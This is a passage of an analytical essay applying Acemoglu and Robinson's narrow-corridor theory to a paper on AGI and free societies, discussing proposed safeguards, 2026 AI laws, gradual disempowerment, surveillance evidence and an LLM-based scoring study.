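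Their working example is Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that lets users add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if enough users rate it helpful, and the algorithm gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. It estimates raters' viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, and discounts support that a shared viewpoint would explain. A large group therefore cannot get a note shown just by voting together. X publishes the code, so outsiders can check how it works.

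This is a good way to find points of agreement, but there are many political questions on which the two sides will not agree. A legislature that acted only on proposals with support from both would leave the status quo in place on most of them. Anyone who can run many accounts could also manipulate the method by building up a record of disagreement between two sets of fake users and then having both sets endorse the same note. AI agents would make this cheaper.

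The natural defence is to check that each participant is a real person, but this could expose people's political views to the government. Bullock and colleagues suggest "identity escrow", in which people reveal only selected parts of their identity in each setting. Citizens could show that they are eligible and have not already voted, without giving their names. The security of democratic input would then depend on the privacy technology described above.

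Digital twins raise harder questions. The 2024 studies that Bullock and colleagues cite are now mostly of historical interest because they tested much weaker models. But the questions that Majumdar and colleagues asked in one of them still apply: who chooses the data that trains a twin, whether that data should include expert opinion as well as what the citizen has said, and whether citizens will keep control of their twins. A twin that takes expert opinion into account might vote more wisely than its owner, but it would no longer simply report what the owner wants.

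The power to set the agenda may matter even more than the twins' accuracy. Whoever controlled an AGI system that drafted and ranked proposals could keep unwelcome options off the list, and even perfectly accurate twins could then choose only among the rest. It would be better to let any sufficiently large group of citizens add a proposal. Bullock and colleagues recommend trying such systems locally and alongside existing institutions, which would leave voters another way to object if something went wrong.

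### Anticipatory regulation

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has caused trouble. Bullock and colleagues want them to prepare for AGI in advance, using scenario planning, forecasting, and small experiments with new rules. They also want regulation to keep up with private uses of AGI and antitrust law to deal with concentrated markets. Bullock's summary proposes that governing bodies from city councils to Congress run exercises on how they would govern if advanced AI were everywhere. Of the proposed safeguards, these most directly address the absent state, because that danger comes largely from governments adapting too slowly.

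By December 2026, the safeguards had some record to judge. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the state laws, and on Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) for the White House accord.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
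| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies by 31 December 2026 |

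Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

This is more adaptation than a pessimist might have expected. The states are also running something like the experiments that Bullock and colleagues recommend, since their laws set different deadlines and only Illinois requires audits. But the adaptation is slow. Illinois's governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits don't start until about 18 months later. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold in that time.

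A more serious limitation is that these measures focus on the companies that develop AI. They may help prevent accidents and misuse, but they barely address the despotic path, because they do little to stop a police force or tax agency from using a perfectly safe model to watch citizens.

### Society's power to organise

Most of the paper's proposals either restrain the state or help it govern better. Few help ordinary people organise, although the corridor theory holds that liberty depends on their doing so. New channels for expressing opinions come closest, but a government can close the channels it runs.

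The made-up example from the earlier sections shows why this might matter. The country at (0.4, 0.85) became despotic when AGI cut only the state's costs. A safeguard that takes 0.05 from the state's capacity reduces the gap to 0.40, but the state rebuilds at low cost, its lead passes 0.52, and society still declines. Adding 0.05 to society's capacity instead produces the same gap, but the country ends up at (1, 1). The state has less room to grow before it reaches its maximum, so society can catch up. This result depends on that maximum and on the numbers chosen, but it shows that weakening the state and strengthening society by the same amount can lead to different outcomes.

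Bullock and colleagues do describe AI agents that could help by negotiating agreements and letting people bind themselves to future actions. For example, workers might each commit to a strike that goes ahead only if 10,000 others join, which would remove much of the risk of going first. The paper presents this as a change AGI may bring, but does not recommend protecting or funding it.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* goes further in this direction. It proposes better monitoring of how governments use AI, freedom of information systems to support that monitoring, a coalition of machine learning researchers at the leading companies, and tools that preserve citizens' ability to coordinate. Some of these measures don't need the government's permission, which is a considerable advantage.

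The paper also does not explain who would make a government adopt limits on itself. Bullock asks governments to require the privacy technology that would block their own surveillance, but the governments people most need protection from would probably refuse. Forethought suggests attaching safeguards to the bills that the US Congress has to pass every year. That gives reformers a regular opportunity, but they would still need legislators who want the limits, or voters organised well enough to insist on them.

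## Rival views of where the danger lies

Published responses to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* are hard to find. The easiest to find, Colin Lewis's *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, is sympathetic. Lewis agrees that both of the dangers the paper describes are real, and adds that inefficiency used to limit police states. Even the Stasi could not watch every East German at once. He also thinks protecting democracy will take international agreements, because AI spreads across borders, whereas the paper mostly considers one country at a time.

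Writers who were not responding to the paper raise harder challenges. Acemoglu worries about AI that falls well short of AGI. Other authors expect governments and companies to stop needing ordinary people, which would end the contest between state and society. Another problem is that the corridor's two axes may have no proper place for an AI company or an armed gang.

### Acemoglu's own view of AI

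Acemoglu applied the corridor to AI a year before Bullock and colleagues did. His 2024 speech defining the two axes began as *Creating another wave of democracy*, his foreword to an Atlantic Council collection published that February.

Acemoglu's account of how democracies get into trouble starts with trust. He and four co-authors found that living in a democracy makes people more supportive of it only if the democracy performs well. People want economic growth and peace, but also honest officials, good public services and low inequality, and he thinks trust between state and society rests on the last three. In his view, Western governments let technology and globalisation enrich the well educated while insisting that everyone would benefit. When people stop trusting the state, they stop cooperating with it, and the contest inside the corridor can turn zero-sum.

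Acemoglu expects AI to make this worse by replacing workers. AI also helps autocrats suppress discontent, but he considers its effect on public debate in democracies more fundamental. He fears that generative AI will add to the partisanship and misinformation that social media spread in the 2010s.

These dangers do not require AGI. In Project Syndicate's *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, Acemoglu warned that AI might bring the job losses and manipulation without the transformative benefits. Fortune's *The Nobel laureate who co-wrote Why Nations Fail warns U.S. democracy won't survive the AI 'jobpocalypse'* reports that he considers the pursuit of AGI the wrong priority. Even so, he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that current models are making real advances in coding and mathematics, but he sees little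 evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

Acemoglu's 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, gives the economic history behind this view. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026) reports that middle-class incomes in the United States grew by 2.5% a year for about three decades after the Second World War, but have grown by only about 0.5% a year in recent decades. Over 30 years, the first rate doubles an income and the second raises it by about 16%. Computers replaced many clerical and factory workers, and the new jobs went mostly to graduates. Politics then divided by education too. *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy?* (2026) quotes Acemoglu's charge that a coalition of graduates and the technology sector has "completely turned its back" on less educated people's economic priorities.

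On this account, society can lose power by splitting, even if the state gains none. Acemoglu's remedy is a "working-class liberalism" that puts jobs, shared prosperity and public services first. He wants AI tools that make workers more effective, a review of how governments tax wages and capital gains, and a stronger voice for workers. He values trade unions partly because they give people practice in governing themselves. In the foreword he also asks civil society groups to defend free speech, including speech some people find uncomfortable, because groups that silence opponents cannot protect society's freedom.

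Bullock and colleagues could reply that governments need to prepare for AGI because companies are trying to build it, whether or not they should. Technology that helps workers also would not stop a police force from using AI to analyze its camera footage. But Acemoglu's argument exposes a gap in their paper. They fear that the state will lose legitimacy by providing poor services, yet they say little about what happens if services are good and most of the gains go to a few people.

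Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if 50% to 70% of people became jobless. The United States was far below that level in 2025. According to Fortune, American companies made 1.2 million layoffs that year, and a little over 50,000 of them, about 4%, were directly related to AI. Fortune also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who argues that economies get new and better jobs through technological improvement. Layoffs are an incomplete measure, however, because a company can also use AI instead of hiring people.

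### When the state no longer needs its people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect the danger to begin with companies replacing their workers with AI. They picture a large company as a pyramid with many junior staff at the bottom. As AI gets better at junior work, the company hires fewer beginners. Later it lays people off, starting near the bottom and moving up, until only the top executives remain, or possibly nobody. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this.

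The "curse" is political. In some countries rich in natural resources, the government gets its money from those resources and has little reason to invest in its people. Drago and Laine think AI could put every government in that position, and companies too.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about states. Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Citizens visibly influence the state through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the state's dependence on them may matter even more. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, whose work on British protest Acemoglu and Robinson also use. Tilly argued that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their citizens.

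The economist Carvalho (2025) takes the argument furthest in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, though he calls his scenario an unlikely extreme. If AI and robots do the work and the fighting, a country's wealth and military strength no longer depend on its population. Elites would then have a reason to dismantle public education and no reason to fund a universal basic income. Carvalho also describes how AI companies could gain influence over government spending. People who lose their jobs stop paying income tax just as they need more welfare, so the government has to turn to those companies for revenue.

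This route to despotism differs from the one Bullock and colleagues describe, in which AGI gives the state new powers. Here people lose a power they already had, and the Red Queen race between state and society ends because society stops competing.

The made-up example from the earlier sections shows how much difference this could make. Suppose society's power becomes harder to build because a strike no longer threatens anyone. Society can maintain its power only if the incentive $h$ exceeds the constant in its marginal cost by at least 0.1, enough to offset decay. But $h$ never rises above about 0.94, so if the constant rises from 0.4 to anything above about 0.84, society's power shrinks wherever the country starts. Even a country at (1, 1) slides to (0, 0.52). In this case AGI closes the corridor altogether, rather than widening or narrowing it or moving a country across its edge, as in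 the earlier examples.

If factory work gave ordinary people power over elites, as Van Noort argued, then automating people's jobs could take that power away. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to displace many workers, but they do not draw this conclusion.

One could argue that people still have time to use their leverage over the state. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This fits the corridor theory, in which the same shock has different effects in different countries. But Norway's government still taxes wages and needs workers, so its experience is weak evidence about a state that could do without both.

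People might also keep some leverage after AGI arrives. Drago and Laine themselves think that robotics is further away, and until it catches up, dockworkers, electricians and soldiers could still refuse to work. Bullock and colleagues mention another possible source of leverage, the "nostalgic" jobs that Korinek and Juelfs expect to survive because people prefer a human to do them. These jobs seem a weak protection, since a government that did not care what people preferred could automate them too.

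The two sides disagree more sharply about who should have powerful AI. Drago and Laine want to spread it widely, first as tools that help people do their jobs and later as systems loyal to individual users. Bullock and colleagues fear that the state will lose control if AGI spreads faster than governments can adapt. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns that bad actors could "run circles around the government". Drago and Laine would respond by strengthening society's defences against AI-enabled catastrophes, which would also remove a reason for concentrating control of AI in a few hands. They thank Krier, one of Bullock's co-authors, for conversations about their technical proposals, so the two groups may disagree less than their theories suggest.

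### Where companies and criminals fit

In describing the path to an absent state, Bullock and colleagues contrast the government with everyone else who might use AGI, including civil society groups, companies and criminals. Acemoglu and Robinson draw the line differently, counting the elites who control the state on the state's side. On their axes, a very powerful AI company belongs with the state only if its owners share control of the state, and being private is not enough to place it with society.

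Carvalho explains how they might get one. To keep up with China, the US government exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. It then helps finance them, chooses which ones will lead, and protects their models from theft the way it protects weapons programmes. The boundary between the companies and the security services gradually disappears. The companies also buy up their suppliers, and once other businesses have reorganised around their models, they raise prices. They could even cut a country off from their models, which Carvalho compares to a national strike, though the power to stop work would have passed from workers to AI companies.

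A country like this could seem to have both an absent state and a despotic one. Its ministries might lack money and skilled staff, while the people who controlled both the companies and the security services could do as they liked.

Carvalho thinks AI companies would have far less market power if AGI were cheap to develop and run, and that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made cheap AGI more likely. But cheap AGI would not give workers their leverage back, because it could replace them just as well as expensive AGI could.

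Carvalho regards competition policy as a critical safeguard, and Bullock and colleagues also want to update antitrust law. But Acemoglu, in an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Harms of AI*, argues that current uses of AI strengthen corporations and governments against workers and citizens, and that promoting competition may not be enough to fix this. He has a point, since ten competing companies could all sell surveillance software to the same police force. Competition would still make it harder for any one company to force concessions from a government.

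Criminals are a separate problem because a gang that uses AI to attack public services weakens the state without helping ordinary people organise. If people fear the gang, it weakens society too. On the corridor diagram, the country moves down and perhaps to the left, whereas the absent state is at the lower right, where society is strong. The Colombian paramilitaries described earlier, which had their own taxes and health clinic, show how awkwardly such groups fit the theory. Dixit's complaint that the theory needs to divide both "state" and "society" into their parts seems especially serious here. The formal model has the same limitation, because the gap between state and society no longer determines who is likely to win when there is a third contestant.

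Bullock and colleagues could defend the two axes as a simplification. They could count a merger between AI companies and the state as a form of despotism, and criminal gangs as a drain on both state and society. Privacy technology would be useful in either case. But the simplification matters for deciding who should get access to AGI, because the paper's term "non-state actors" covers both tenants' associations and militias, and giving AGI to each would have very different effects.

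### Evidence on surveillance and cyberattacks

Some good evidence supports Acemoglu's claim that AI already helps autocrats. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China using data on government contracts and local unrest since the early 2010s. It found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also innovated more afterwards and were more likely to export their products.

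This supports the view that ordinary AI can weaken society's ability to organise, long before AGI. It also suggests a feedback loop, since repression creates demand for the technology, which then improves. But China was already far outside the corridor, so the study cannot show whether the same technology would push out a free country, where courts and voters might stop the police from using it that way.

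There is less evidence that AI weakens states. Bullock and colleagues mention an AI agent that found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. Criminals could use such an agent to break into a public agency, but the agency could use one to find and fix flaws in its own systems. The example makes AI-aided attacks on governments plausible but does not show whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

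### Measuring the corridor

Testing any of these views properly would require measuring state and societal power over time. Acemoglu and Robinson's book describes many countries' paths but does not plot them. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) used four AI models to plot twelve countries, including the United States, China, Chile and Somalia.

For each decade up to 2020, a model listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened the state and society. It then scored each side from 0 to 10, given a fixed set of descriptions and its earlier scores for the country. Most countries ended up roughly where one would expect from the book. Chile, for example, leaves the corridor with the 1973 coup and moves back towards it after 1990.

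Songhori measured how far the four models agreed on changes from decade to decade, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.68 for the state. For society, it was 0.66 in the results table but 0.70 in the text. Researchers usually treat values between 0.67 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions.

Songhori also compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings. Changes in the society scores matched V-Dem's moderately well for some countries, with a correlation of 0.66 for China. For the state scores, the correlation was close to zero in several cases, including 0.04 for France and 0.07 for the United Kingdom. One reason is that the V-Dem measure covers a government's authority over its territory, which barely changes once a state is established. The poor match therefore does not prove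 the models' state scores wrong, but it leaves them with little outside support.

A bigger concern is that the models have already learned the theory. Claude Opus 4.8's list of events in Britain from 1829 to 1838 included a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as an example of a country moving within the corridor. The model's score for Britain may partly repeat the book's interpretation, so a score that places Britain in the corridor is weak evidence for the theory.

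The Democratic Republic of the Congo shows the problem with using two axes more clearly. Its final scores are about 3.2 for both state and society. Songhori counts a country as inside the corridor when its two scores are close, so the Congo qualifies, even though it is included as an example of an Absent Leviathan. A small gap can mean that state and society keep each other in check, or that both are too weak to do so.

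The scores stop in 2020, so they cannot show any effect of advanced AI. Extending the exercise would be cheap, since the whole of it cost about $15 in model usage fees. The difficult part would be deciding how to score a company that is neither part of the state nor part of organised society.
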